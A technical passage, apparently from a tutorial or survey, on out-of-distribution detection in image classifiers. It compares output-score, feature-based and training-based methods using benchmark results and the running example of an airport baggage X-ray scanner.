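Later methods change the feature vector just before the last layer. Because the last layer adds up weighted features, one very large feature can produce a high logit by itself. ReAct (2021) limits this effect by replacing every feature above a ceiling c with c. The user usually sets c to a high percentile of the feature values that familiar images produce. ReAct then recomputes the logits from the clipped features and uses their energy as the score.

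Suppose four features all have a weight of 1 for "knife" and the offset is zero. A familiar knife gives feature values of 2, 2, 2 and 2, and a logit of 8. An unfamiliar object gives 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 7, and a logit of 7.5, so the two are hard to tell apart. Clipping the feature values at 2.5 leaves the knife's logit at 8 but reduces the unfamiliar object's to 3.0. Clipping helps when unfamiliar images produce a few extreme values like this and familiar images seldom do.

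Other methods reshape the vector differently. ASH sets most of the smaller features to zero, and SCALE multiplies the whole vector by a factor it computes from the features. All of these methods need very little computation per image. *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) compared them on ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The unfamiliar images came from five collections of animals and plants, scenes, textures and miscellaneous objects, all of which count as far novelty. The figures are averages over the five collections.

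| Score | Miss rate at 5% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 78.1% | 74.3% |
| ODIN | 77.6% | 59.0% |
| Maximum logit | 68.8% | 72.3% |
| Energy | 50.3% | 87.3% |
| ReAct | 51.6% | 87.5% |
| ASH | 54.5% | 86.0% |
| SCALE | 49.0% | 88.1% |

Most of the improvement here comes from energy, and reshaping adds almost nothing. Hassan and colleagues ran several of the older methods on networks that the original papers had not included, so the table does not contradict the gains reported in those papers, but it does make it risky to assume that a gain carries over to other networks. On Swin-B, a transformer rather than a convolutional network, SCALE missed 97.6% of the unfamiliar images and its AUROC was far worse than chance.

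DAVIS acts one step earlier, at the pooling that produces the feature vector. In most convolutional networks, pooling averages each feature's grid of responses. A seven-by-seven grid with one response of 9.8 and 48 zeros has an average of 0.2, and so does a grid with 0.2 everywhere. DAVIS either replaces the average with the maximum, which is 9.8 for the first grid and 0.2 for the second, or adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average. The standard deviation is about 1.4 for the first grid and zero for the second. The existing last layer then computes logits from the new features, or another detector uses them directly. The idea came from measurements on a smaller network, where CIFAR-10 photographs and textures consistently differed more in the maximum than in the average.

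In the ImageNet tests, DAVIS combined with SCALE lowered the miss rate of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, by about 8% relative to SCALE alone. The relative reductions were about 20% on EfficientNet-B0 and 6% on both DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-V2, each against the best existing method. On near novelty, the reduction for ResNet-50 was only 2.6%. Hassan and colleagues reported the best combination for each network, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is. On ConvNeXt-B, DAVIS worked best with a distance between feature vectors rather than an output score.

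### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis is that a score such as maximum logit works mainly because an unfamiliar image lacks familiar features, not because the network detects anything new in it. A knife activates many of the features that have positive weights for "knife". An unfamiliar object activates fewer of the features that matter to any known class, so all the logits stay low. The network has no feature for the new object because nothing in training required one. Dietterich and Guyer compare this to a 1970 experiment in which kittens raised among only vertical or only horizontal lines later ignored a rod held the other way.

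In one experiment, a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes produced an average of about ten features with a value above 1 for images from those classes, and about six for images from the other four.

In a second experiment, Dietterich and Guyer traced the drop in the logits to particular features. They trained the network on eight kinds of object, including dogs, boats and trains, and used seven others, including cats, buses and sofas, as the unfamiliar ones. To find which features depended on the object, they blurred the object in each familiar photograph and left the background sharp. In the unfamiliar photograph with the highest novelty score, features that normally signal the presence of the predicted object accounted for 6.2 points of the drop in the top logit, and all other object-related features for 1.3. Across all 857 unfamiliar photographs, the same presence features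 explained nearly all the variation in the score. However, the score was a weak detector of novelty, with an AUROC of only 67%.

The hypothesis also led to three predictions. The first was that maximum logit would beat the Mahalanobis score. The Mahalanobis score measures how far a feature vector lies from the average of the nearest class, and it gives weight to features that no class needs. With some CIFAR-10 classes held out, maximum logit had an AUROC of 88.3% and Mahalanobis had 59.7%. With CIFAR-100 classes, the figures were 75.7% and 54.0%.

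The second prediction was that hiding a familiar object would make its image look novel. Blurring the familiar objects lowered the AUROC from 67.1% to 54.0%, close to chance. This is weak support, because such heavy blurring would change almost any score that depends on the object. The third prediction was that training on additional classes would improve detection by creating more features. Adding 80 classes to a ten-class network raised the AUROC of maximum logit from 75.7% to 88.6%. Mahalanobis reached only 58.8% with the same training, so richer features alone were not enough for good detection.

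Liu and colleagues' results contradict the first prediction. On their CIFAR-100 network, Mahalanobis had an AUROC of 84.1% and missed 54.0% of the unfamiliar images, while energy had an AUROC of 79.6% and missed 73.6%. Their unfamiliar images came from other datasets, and they note that Mahalanobis needs tuning, sometimes with additional data. Dietterich and Guyer held out classes from the same dataset, which is a harder test and closer to the case of a new object in an ordinary bag. The hypothesis therefore fits logit-based scores well, but this doesn't mean that measuring distance between features must fail.

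### A laptop and an unseen object in one bag

If the hypothesis is right, a familiar object can hide an unfamiliar one in the same image. Dietterich and Guyer state that the familiar object activates its usual features, so the top logit stays high and the new object goes undetected. Their blurring experiment did not test this, because they had removed all photographs with several objects. Nearly all bags contain several items, so a baggage scanner would normally face this situation.

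Each feature is an average over the grid and each logit is a weighted sum of features, so the logit is itself an average over positions. Suppose a bag with a laptop, shoes and clothes gives a value of 8 for the "clear" logit at each of 49 positions. If a stun gun covers three of those positions and reduces their values to 0, the logit falls from 8 to 8 × 46/49, or about 7.5. Ordinary differences in packing could change it by that much, so a threshold that catches the stun gun would also flag many harmless bags. In a real network, the value at each position also depends on the surrounding image, which makes the drop less predictable. Taking the maximum over positions, as DAVIS can, would not help if the maximum comes from the laptop.

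The logit for "clear" may come partly from the absence of handgun and knife features, and a stun gun without a barrel or blade would not reduce that part. The output scores could therefore be least sensitive to unfamiliar objects in bags the classifier labels "clear", where an alarm matters most.

OpenMax may behave differently, because it depends on the whole pattern of logits. Bendale and Boult noticed that it often rejected photographs with several objects. For example, it rejected a photograph of a lizard and a jeep, both from known classes, but accepted separate crops of each. This tendency could help with the laptop and the stun gun, but it would also produce alarms for harmless combinations of objects, which most luggage contains.

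Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the objects first and scoring each one separately. In a crop around the stun gun, the laptop no longer contributes to the logits, and the absence of familiar features is much easier to detect. The classifier for this task needs classes for laptops, shoes and other common items, because a four-class network groups them all under "clear".

Scoring regions leaves several problems unsolved. An object detector trained on known items may not draw a box around an unknown one, and an object without a box gets no score. A fixed grid of crops avoids this, but it cuts familiar objects into pieces, and a piece of a shoe can look as unfamiliar as a partly hidden shoe. In an X-ray image, objects overlap instead of hiding each other, so a crop around a stun gun packed under a laptop still contains the laptop. Tests on real X-ray images are needed to measure how often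 this happens.

Each additional region adds another chance of a false alarm. If a bag has 20 regions and each independently triggers a false alarm 1% of the time, about 18% of harmless bags (1 − 0.99²⁰) will trigger at least one. Keeping the rate per bag at 5% would require a rate of about 0.26% per region, and a threshold that strict would miss more unfamiliar objects.

### New classes that resemble known ones

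Separating the objects doesn't help when the new object has familiar features. In *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) measured how detection changes with how closely new objects resemble the training classes. They trained ResNet-50 networks on photographs of 745 bird species or 1,501 insect species, and used a biological family tree to sort other species by their distance from the training classes. They trained the networks from scratch because ImageNet, which is often used for pretraining, may include some of the species treated as new.

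For the closest new species, maximum logit had an AUROC of 68.0% on birds and 75.3% on insects. In almost a third of random pairs, an image of a new bird species got a lower novelty score than an image of a familiar one. Lang and colleagues call this the familiarity trap, in which the network confidently mistakes a new class for a similar known one. Dietterich and Guyer found a smaller effect in the same direction on ImageNet, where maximum logit had an AUROC of 81.8% on an easy set of new classes and 73.2% on a hard set. Vaze and colleagues had chosen both sets by their distance from the known classes in a tree of categories.

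Maximum logit was the best score for close relatives of the training classes and for most of the range of distances, but disagreement among five separately trained networks worked better for the most distant organisms, the plants and fungi. Maximum logit also did worse on plants and fungi than on animals one step closer to the training classes. Lang and colleagues suggest that plants were familiar as backgrounds in the training photographs, which would fit the familiarity hypothesis.

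In baggage screening, the harm from assigning a new object to a known class depends on which class it resembles. A box cutter labelled "knife" still gets searched, but a stun gun built into the case of a torch looks like an ordinary item, so it gets both the label "clear" and a low novelty score.

### When to use an output score

An output score is most suitable when the network cannot be retrained, images usually contain one main object, and the expected novelty looks clearly different from the training classes. Energy is a reasonable first choice because it needs no tuning and had a lower miss rate than softmax in both the CIFAR and ConvNeXt-B comparisons. Clipping or scaling the features is worth adding only after testing it on the operator's own network, and ODIN's pixel adjustment is hard to justify without realistic unfamiliar images for tuning. None of these methods protects against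 someone who alters the image file to raise a logit.

The outputs a scanner provides can determine which score an operator uses, regardless of how well each score performs. Some commercial scanners may report only class probabilities, and the energy cannot be recovered from those because the softmax removes any constant added to all the logits. The differences between logits can still be recovered, since log p_k − log p_j equals z_k − z_j. An operator with all the probabilities at full precision can therefore subtract the average of their logarithms from the logarithm of the largest. This gives z_max − z̄, which largely determines ODIN's score at high temperature. If the vendor supplies only the label and its confidence, the softmax score is the only one available.

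An output score for a whole bag of mixed luggage is too insensitive to be the only check for unfamiliar objects, but it can still catch a badly degraded scan or a bag with hardly any familiar content. Improving the classifier may help more than changing the scoring formula, since Vaze and colleagues found that networks with better accuracy on known classes also tend to detect unknown ones better. But even a very accurate classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes, so some researchers argue that its outputs measure the wrong thing for novelty detection.

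## Scoring an image from the network's internal features

The last layer of the baggage classifier reduces the feature vector to four logits. In ResNet-50 the feature vector has 2,048 numbers, so it can change in at least 2,044 independent directions without changing any logit. If a stun gun shifts the vector only in those directions, the energy and maximum logit scores stay the same, but a score computed from the feature vector can change. Feature scores are still post-hoc, but they need the training images, or statistics taken from them, to establish where the features of familiar images lie.

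### The Mahalanobis score

The standard feature score comes from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). It treats each class as a cloud of points, one for each training image, and measures how far a new image lies from the nearest cloud. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, set out the version now in general use, which reads only the feature vector just before the logits:

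1. Run all the training images through the network and average the feature vectors φ of each class c. This gives the class mean μ_c.
2. Subtract from every training vector the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from all the differences. The matrix records how much each feature varies around its class mean and how the features vary together. All classes share it.
3. For a new image, compute the squared distance to each class mean: d_c² = (φ − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ_c).
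4. Take the smallest of these squared distances as the novelty score.

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which familiar images vary little. Suppose the feature vector has only two numbers, the nearest class mean is at (0, 0), and the two features vary independently with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. Their variances are 4 and 0.25, so a point (a, b) has a squared distance of a²/4 + b²/0.25. This is 9/4 = 2.25 for (3, 0) and 4/0.25 = 16 for (0, 2). The point (0, 2) is closer to the mean in straight-line distance, but it is four standard deviations away, while (3, 0) is only one and a half.

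The calculation assumes that the images of each class form a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. The class "clear" fits this assumption poorly because it covers everything from a briefcase of papers to a suitcase full of shoes. Few real bags may lie near its mean, and its wide spread inflates the shared matrix for the other three classes too, so a bag has to be very strange to get a high score. Estimating the matrix also requires many training images. With 2,048 features, it has no inverse unless there are more than 2,048 of them.

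### Subtracting the background

The relative Mahalanobis score, a variant from 2021, fits one more Gaussian to all the training images, regardless of class. It subtracts the squared distance under this global Gaussian from the squared distance to the nearest class. The subtraction is meant to improve detection of near novelty by cancelling variation unrelated to the classes.

In the two-feature example, suppose the classes differ only along the first feature. The global standard deviation might then be 4 for the first feature and still 0.5 for the second. If the global mean is also at (0, 0), the point (3, 0) has a global squared distance of 9/16, or about 0.56, and its relative score is 2.25 − 0.56 = 1.69. The point (0, 2) has a global squared distance of 16, so its relative score is zero. Subtracting the global distance helps if the second feature measures something irrelevant, such as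 the overall brightness of the scan, but if stun guns differ from ordinary luggage only in that feature, it removes the evidence needed to flag them.

### Normalising the features

Müller and Hein studied why the Mahalanobis score works very well on some networks and badly on others of similar accuracy. They found that the length of the feature vector varies far more than the Gaussian assumption allows, both between classes and within them. In SwinV2-B, a transformer, images with long vectors got high novelty scores and images with short vectors got low ones, whether or not they were familiar. Many unfamiliar images had short vectors and were therefore accepted as familiar.

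Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length before computing the means, covariance and distances, so only the vector's direction matters. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8). For SwinV2-B, this made the spread of each class more similar. It also distributed false alarms more evenly across classes. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the flagged familiar images came from 728 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of 634.

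Normalising the feature vector is especially useful for blank or faulty scans. An image of a single colour produces little activity in the network and therefore a short feature vector, which the original score tends to rate as familiar. In a test on 17 kinds of synthetic image, mostly noise and plain patterns, the original score missed at least 10% of the images for five kinds with a ConvNeXtV2 network, ten with SwinV2 and 14 with a CLIP-based transformer. The normalised score missed less than 10% of every kind with all three networks. However, normalising discards the vector's length, and a short vector is itself a sign of novelty if the familiarity hypothesis is right and unfamiliar objects activate fewer features.

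### Nearest neighbours and ViM

A nearest-neighbour score does not assume that the clouds have a particular shape. It stores the normalised feature vector of every training image, finds the stored vectors closest to the new one, and uses the distance to the k-th closest as the novelty score. With k = 50, a few mislabelled training scans cannot make the images near them score as familiar. The score suits a class as mixed as "clear", because a briefcase of papers only has to resemble other briefcases, not the average bag. However, the search takes more computation as the training set grows.

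ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines features with logits. It finds the main directions in which familiar feature vectors vary, removes the new vector's components along those directions, and measures the length of what remains. It rescales this length to be comparable to a typical top logit and uses it as the logit of an extra, virtual class. The softmax probability of the virtual class is the novelty score.

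For example, the exponentials of the knife bag's four logits add up to about 66.4. If its remainder gives a virtual logit of 2, whose exponential is 7.4, the virtual class gets 7.4/73.8, or 10%. Another bag with the same four logits but a larger remainder might have a virtual logit of 5, which would give its virtual class 148.4/214.8, or 69%. Energy and softmax would each give the two bags the same score.

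### The Vendi novelty score

*Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) measures an image's novelty by how much it would raise the diversity of a class, instead of by distance. The measure of diversity is the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct items in a collection. A set of identical feature vectors has a score of 1, whatever its size, and N vectors at right angles to one another have a score of N. If a class consists of four identical vectors, adding a fifth copy leaves the score at 1, while adding a vector at right angles to them raises it to 25/17, or about 1.47.

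To make this fast, Pasarkar and Dieng keep only one direction for each class, the direction u_c along which its normalised feature vectors line up best. For a class with a large number N_c of training images, the logarithm of the diversity then rises by approximately

(2/N_c) × (1 − (u_c · h)² / λ_c)

where h is the new image's normalised feature vector and λ_c is the average of (u_c · h)² over the class's training images. The rise is close to zero for a typical member of the class and largest for a vector at right angles to u_c. The detector multiplies it by N_c, so that large and small classes count alike, and adds up the results for the most probable classes, weighted by their softmax probabilities. It can also subtract a similar term for the whole training set, as the relative Mahalanobis score does.

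The Vendi score had an average AUROC of 88.5% across a ResNet-50 and two transformers trained on ImageNet, compared with 86.8% for the relative version of Mahalanobis++ and 79.1% for nearest neighbours. On the hardest set of new classes, its AUROC was 75.2%. It worked equally well with only 1% of the training images, or about 13 per class, which matters to an operator whose vendor will release only a small sample. On ResNet-50 alone, however, SCALE did better. Pasarkar and Dieng chose the three settings of their method by testing it on images of random noise, which they acknowledge may not represent the novel images that appear in use.

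### What each score must store and compute

The table assumes a baggage scanner with four classes, 2,048 features, 100,000 training scans and four bytes for each stored number.

| Score | What it stores | Memory | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, Mahalanobis++ | Four class means and one covariance matrix | 17 MB | 4.2 million |
| Relative Mahalanobis | The same, plus a global mean and a second matrix | 34 MB | 8.4 million |
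| Nearest neighbours | Every training feature vector | 819 MB | 205 million |
| ViM | The main directions of the training features | Up to 17 MB | Up to 4.2 million |
| Vendi novelty | One direction per class and one for the whole set | 0.04 MB | About 10,000 |

Pasarkar and Dieng measured 0.78 milliseconds per image for their score on ResNet-50 and 64.66 milliseconds for the relative version of Mahalanobis++, including the time the network itself takes. They describe the computation for Mahalanobis scores as proportional to the number of classes times the square of the number of features, which is over 4 billion multiplications for ImageNet. But because all classes share one matrix, a program can transform the class means in advance, transform each image's feature vector once, and then compute ordinary distances between them. This takes only about 10 million multiplications, so better programming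 should remove much of the difference in time. With four classes, any of these scores except perhaps nearest neighbours adds very little to the network's own computation.

### Results on convolutional networks

Müller and Hein compared the scores on 44 ImageNet networks, using unfamiliar images from five collections that include both near and far novelty. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that each score missed at a 5% false-alarm rate, for five of the convolutional networks and for the average of all 44.

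| Network | Energy | Nearest neighbours | ViM | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.9% | 67.8% | 53.1% | 49.5% | 52.0% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-101 | 82.8% | 53.6% | 50.5% | 45.9% | 43.5% | 55.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 82.1% | 52.0% | 49.7% | 44.4% | 38.3% | 51.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 90.9% | 58.7% | 52.8% | 54.2% | 44.6% | 50.0% |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 71.0% | 45.6% | 52.2% | 47.3% | 40.2% | 43.6% |
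| Average of 44 | 53.0% | 48.9% | 41.9% | 42.5% | 34.9% | 41.8% |

Normalising helped on 41 of the 44 networks, and ResNet-50 is one of the three exceptions. All the feature scores did much better than energy on these five networks. On ResNet-50, energy was worse than the plain softmax score, which missed 72.0%.

The training method can matter as much as the architecture. Müller and Hein also tested a ResNet-50 trained to pull images of the same class together in feature space. On that network, the original Mahalanobis score missed 95.5% of the unfamiliar images, Mahalanobis++ missed 44.5%, and energy missed 47.3%. An operator who knows only that a scanner contains "a ResNet-50" therefore cannot choose a score from published tables. Even the best result for a convolutional network in the table missed more than a third of the unfamiliar images.

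### The argument that the scores measure the wrong thing

Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that better formulas cannot solve the problem. The operator wants to know whether an image comes from a different distribution than the training images. An output score measures how unsure the classifier is about which known label to assign, and a feature score measures how far the image's feature vector is from the training vectors. Both scores can correlate with novelty, but neither measures it directly, because training did not require the network to represent the difference between familiar images and all others.

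An ambiguous familiar image can therefore get a higher output score than an unfamiliar one. When Li and colleagues compared ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes with unfamiliar photographs, the output scores separated them with an AUROC of only about 60%. A small network, trained to tell cars from trucks, labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it did real trucks.

Feature scores also fail if the network never learned what distinguishes an unfamiliar object from the classes it knows. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. When they tested it with dogs as the unfamiliar images, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. The feature vectors of dogs lay almost entirely among those of cats, because what distinguishes a cat from an airplane or a truck also distinguishes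 a dog from them. For the same reason, a baggage network trained to separate weapons from ordinary luggage could give a stun gun feature vectors like those of torches and electric shavers.

### The oracle test

The dog experiment used very few classes, so Li and colleagues looked for the same fault in two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. To find out whether the feature vectors could be used to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones at all, they trained a linear classifier on correctly labelled vectors of both kinds and tested it on held-out vectors. They call this classifier an oracle because it has information that no real detector has.

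On the harder test sets, the oracle still could not fully separate the two kinds of image. The hardest was ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs from classes that do not overlap in meaning with the 1,000 training classes. Li and colleagues count the gap between the oracle's AUROC and a perfect AUROC as irreducible error, which no feature-based score could remove.

That claim is slightly too strong, because the oracle can only draw a flat boundary. Suppose familiar images cluster around (0, 0) and unfamiliar ones lie at both (0, 2) and (0, −2). No straight line separates the two kinds, but the Mahalanobis score from the earlier example is 16 for both unfamiliar points. A poor oracle result is therefore strong evidence, but not proof, that the features lack the information, since a curved boundary might still separate the images.

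Even where the oracle succeeded, a second source of error remained, because a distance adds up all the features and most are irrelevant to any particular kind of novelty. To measure this effect, Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to familiar and unfamiliar feature vectors together. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC on the unfamiliar images being tested. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average.

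An operator couldn't obtain this gain on unknown objects, because choosing the directions requires examples of the novelty. The choice also doesn't carry over to other kinds of novelty: with one of the transformers, the 32 directions that helped on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. The relative Mahalanobis score and ViM are also designed to reduce the influence of irrelevant features, but they use only statistics of familiar images. On ImageNet-OOD, they gave practically no improvement over the Mahalanobis score with the transformers. They helped with the ResNets, but performed worse than the version with hand-picked directions.

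The two-feature example shows why the spread of familiar images is a poor guide to which directions matter for detection. Σ⁻¹ discounts the first feature because familiar images vary widely along it. If stun guns lie at (3, 0), they get an ordinary score, and an unweighted distance would detect them better. Li and colleagues found this pattern in a ResNet-50. As they gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that treats all directions alike, detection on ImageNet-OOD improved at every step, even though the Gaussian model fitted the familiar images less well each time. This conflicts with Müller and Hein's explanation that normalising helps because it makes the Gaussian model fit better. Normalising may well help for other reasons, but a better fit to familiar images does not reliably mean better detection.

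### Usefulness without complete coverage

The best reply to Li and colleagues is that a detector can be useful without catching every kind of novelty. On ResNet-152, Mahalanobis++ caught about 62% of the unfamiliar images at a 5% false-alarm rate. In baggage screening, catching even a third of the unfamiliar weapons that the classifier would have cleared could justify searching one ordinary bag in twenty. Training on more varied images can also improve the features themselves, as Dietterich and Guyer's experiment with 80 added classes suggests.

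Li and colleagues tested this second point on twelve networks of increasing size, and their results partly support it. On ImageNet-OOD, maximum logit missed 80.4% of the unfamiliar images with a ResNet-50 and 44.8% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large transformer trained on internet-scale data. They recommend that anyone using a classifier for detection train it on many classes. But the oracle error fell very slowly with size and was still above 5% for the largest network. The best ordinary score stayed well below the oracle at every size, and choosing the directions with knowledge of the novelty closed much of that gap. Larger networks therefore had more of the information needed, but the scores still could not isolate it without that knowledge.

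Some of the improvement may also come from networks having already learned the "new" classes. The photographs in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection often used for pretraining. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks, and those pretrained on ImageNet-21K detected ImageNet-OOD images much better than others with nearly the same accuracy on familiar classes. This is a real benefit if the pretraining images include the object that later turns up, but collections of photographs contain few X-ray images of objects such as stun guns.

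The reply is weaker still for systems that work with only one kind of image, such as baggage scanners. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) used datasets such as tissue slides, satellite images and leaf diseases, and held out a third of each dataset's classes as new content. They compared a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on the remaining classes with a small DINOv2 network that had not been trained on that dataset. The figures are average AUROCs over ten datasets.

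| Features and score | Images from other fields | New classes from the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained DINOv2, nearest neighbours | 99.6% | 65.1% |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50, softmax | 87.4% | 78.3% |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50, energy | 87.6% | 78.0% |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50, nearest neighbours | 91.1% | 76.1% |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50, Mahalanobis | 94.4% | 78.4% |

The general-purpose features were almost perfect at distinguishing a street photograph from a tissue slide, but they were the worst at detecting a new kind of tissue. The fine-tuned features had the opposite weakness. Yang, Kar and colleagues argue that when every training image is a tissue slide, the network tends to lose the features that identify a tissue slide, because they don't help to tell the classes apart. They prove that these features vanish in an idealised case where the network keeps only the information needed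 for the labels, but acknowledge that their experiments don't measure this loss of features directly.

They also combined the two networks. DINOv2 first rejects images that are farther from the training set than 99% of the training images, and the fine-tuned network scores the rest. With Mahalanobis as the second score, the AUROC was 96.3% on images from other fields and 78.6% on new classes. With nearest neighbours, it was 99.2% and 75.8%. In a baggage scanner, such a filter would help catch corrupted files and misrouted images. The stun gun corresponds to the last column of the table, where the filter added nothing and the softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores were within half a percentage point of one another. Trying more scoring formulas is therefore unlikely to help much with this kind of novelty.

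### A check to run before building a detector

An operator can use the oracle test as an inexpensive check, because it needs only the trained network and some examples of the expected novelty. Staff could scan several hundred ordinary bags twice, once as they are and once with an added object absent from the training images, such as a stun gun or a box cutter. Using the same bags and machine for both scans prevents the linear classifier from succeeding by recognising differences in machine or packing style.

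The network then converts every scan to a feature vector, and the operator trains a linear classifier to separate bags with the object from bags without it. Both scans of a bag must go into the same set, either training or test. The two sets should contain different models of stun gun, or the classifier may learn to recognise only one model. With 2,048 features and a few hundred scans, a linear classifier can separate its training data perfectly by chance, so it needs a penalty on large weights and should be judged only on the test scans. With 200 test scans of each kind, an AUROC of 90% is uncertain by about three percentage points either way. The operator should also compute a novelty score, such as Mahalanobis++, for the same test scans.

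If the linear classifier reaches only 65% on stun guns, the network's features contain little information about them, and no novelty score based on those features is likely to do well. A small non-linear classifier can confirm this. Improving the features would then help more than refining the score, for instance by training the network on more classes of ordinary objects or by scoring each region of the bag separately. The operator can repeat the check on cropped regions to see whether the rest of the luggage was obscuring the object.

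*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) compared a linear classifier with novelty scores on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar images. The linear classifier had an AUROC of 95.3%, and the better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores had 63.5%. A good oracle result therefore does not guarantee a good detector, because the features can contain information that the novelty score does not capture without labels. An operator who finds a similar gap should use the new scans to teach the classifier a "stun gun" class.

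When both figures are high, a detector is worth building for that kind of object. The operator should repeat the check for each kind.

The check is valid only if the object is missing from both the network's training data and the statistics used to compute the novelty score. Otherwise the result can be misleading, as Balachandran found when he tested a detector on scanned documents. He treated memos as the unfamiliar class, although the network had trained on them and the detector had used them to establish what was familiar. The linear classifier separated memos perfectly, but the detector's AUROC was 32.6%, far below chance. After he removed memos and retrained the network, the same detector reached 91.1%. The equivalent mistake could occur at an airport if stun guns had gone unnoticed in archived scans labeled "clear".

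## Training for detection or adding a second model

A post-hoc score can use only what the classifier learned in order to distinguish its own classes. If the stun gun check gives a poor result, the operator can retrain the classifier so that unfamiliar scans produce different outputs, or keep it unchanged and run a second model alongside it. Some of these methods need unfamiliar images for training and others need only images of harmless bags, so the choice often depends on which images the operator has.

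### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure, the method that Hendrycks and colleagues introduced, trains the classifier on two sets of images at once. One is the usual labelled training set. The other consists of outliers, images that belong to none of the classes, and for these the target is an even split of the probability. The loss is

average over familiar images of [−log p_y] + λ × average over outliers of [−(log p₁ + … + log p_K)/K]

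where p_y is the probability of the correct label. If the knife bag with 82.3% confidence were an outlier, its contribution to the second average would be 2.32. The minimum is log 4, or about 1.39, which the network reaches when all four classes get 25%. The constant λ sets the weight of the outliers, and Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images. After training, the operator computes the softmax score as before, at no extra cost per bag.

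For the CIFAR networks, Hendrycks and colleagues took the outliers from a huge collection of small web pictures, after removing the CIFAR images. Ten additional passes of training were enough to reduce false alarms. With the networks set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar test images, the share of familiar images wrongly flagged fell from 34.9% to 9.5% for CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 38.5% for CIFAR-100.

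A network trained with outliers may learn to recognise only those outliers. This happened when Hendrycks and colleagues used distorted, noisy images. The network memorised the noise pattern and detected other novelty no better than before. Images from a generator network raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 88.1% to 89.6%, while real pictures raised it to 97.2%. More varied outliers also improved detection. A CIFAR-10 network's average AUPR rose from 78.5% with ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers to 85.1% with 30, but further classes added almost nothing.

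Training on varied outliers can also help a network reject images quite different from those outliers. A network that reads house numbers became better at rejecting icons after training with ordinary web pictures as outliers, and its false alarm rate at 95% detection fell from 11.4% to 0.3%.

A baggage scanner is a less favourable case, because web photographs look nothing like X-ray images. The network could minimise the loss by learning to tell photographs from X-rays, which would not help it find a stun gun. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes this as overfitting to the difference in appearance between datasets. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) found that random natural images are of little use for training a detector to find faults in manufactured goods, and warns that the method struggles when normal images are very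 diverse or anomalies are subtle. Luggage contents vary widely, and a stun gun can be hard to spot among chargers and cables. Useful outliers would have to be scans from the operator's own machines, showing many kinds of object that the training set lacks. These objects need not be dangerous, so the operator could produce some of the scans in a few days by packing bags with odd household goods.

### The larger benchmarks

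Wang and colleagues tested whether the advantage of outlier exposure holds on harder problems. On the usual small benchmark, with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and maximum logit as the score, outlier exposure raised the average AUROC from 94.4% to 98.6% on images from other datasets and from 90.3% to 93.6% on held-out classes.

The next experiments used ResNet-50 networks and larger images, with outliers from either Places, a collection of scenes, or YFCC15M, a collection of about 15 million web photographs. The table gives the AUROC on the hard sets, whose new classes most resemble the familiar ones.

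| Training | ImageNet | Birds | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.1% | 79.3% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| Outlier exposure with Places | 75.6% | 73.8% | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| Outlier exposure with YFCC15M | 72.6% | 70.3% | 71.3% | 66.6% |

Outlier exposure did worse than ordinary training in seven of these eight comparisons. Over all ten of their large test sets, which include easier new classes and changed appearance, the mean AUROC works out at 82.7% for ordinary training, 79.1% with Places and 74.0% with YFCC15M. (The paper prints slightly lower averages for the two exposed networks, which do not match its own columns.)

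To explain the reversal, Wang and colleagues measured the distance in feature space between each unfamiliar test set and the outliers used in training. Detection was better when the two were closer. On the small benchmark, the nearest neighbours of the unfamiliar test images were mostly training outliers, so the network had already trained on similar images. On the large benchmark, this was often not the case. They conclude that outlier exposure is the most effective training method when the outliers resemble the unfamiliar images encountered later, and that finding such outliers for realistic problems is very hard.

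Outlier exposure can still perform poorly when the outliers come from the same collection as the familiar images. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used 100 ImageNet classes as familiar images and 800 others as outliers. Plain outlier exposure reached an AUROC of 85.8%, but its FPR95 of 69.2% is too high for screening under either definition of that measure. Li and colleagues also found that outlier exposure lowered the classifier's accuracy on familiar images and on images with changed appearance.

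### A small, specialised dataset

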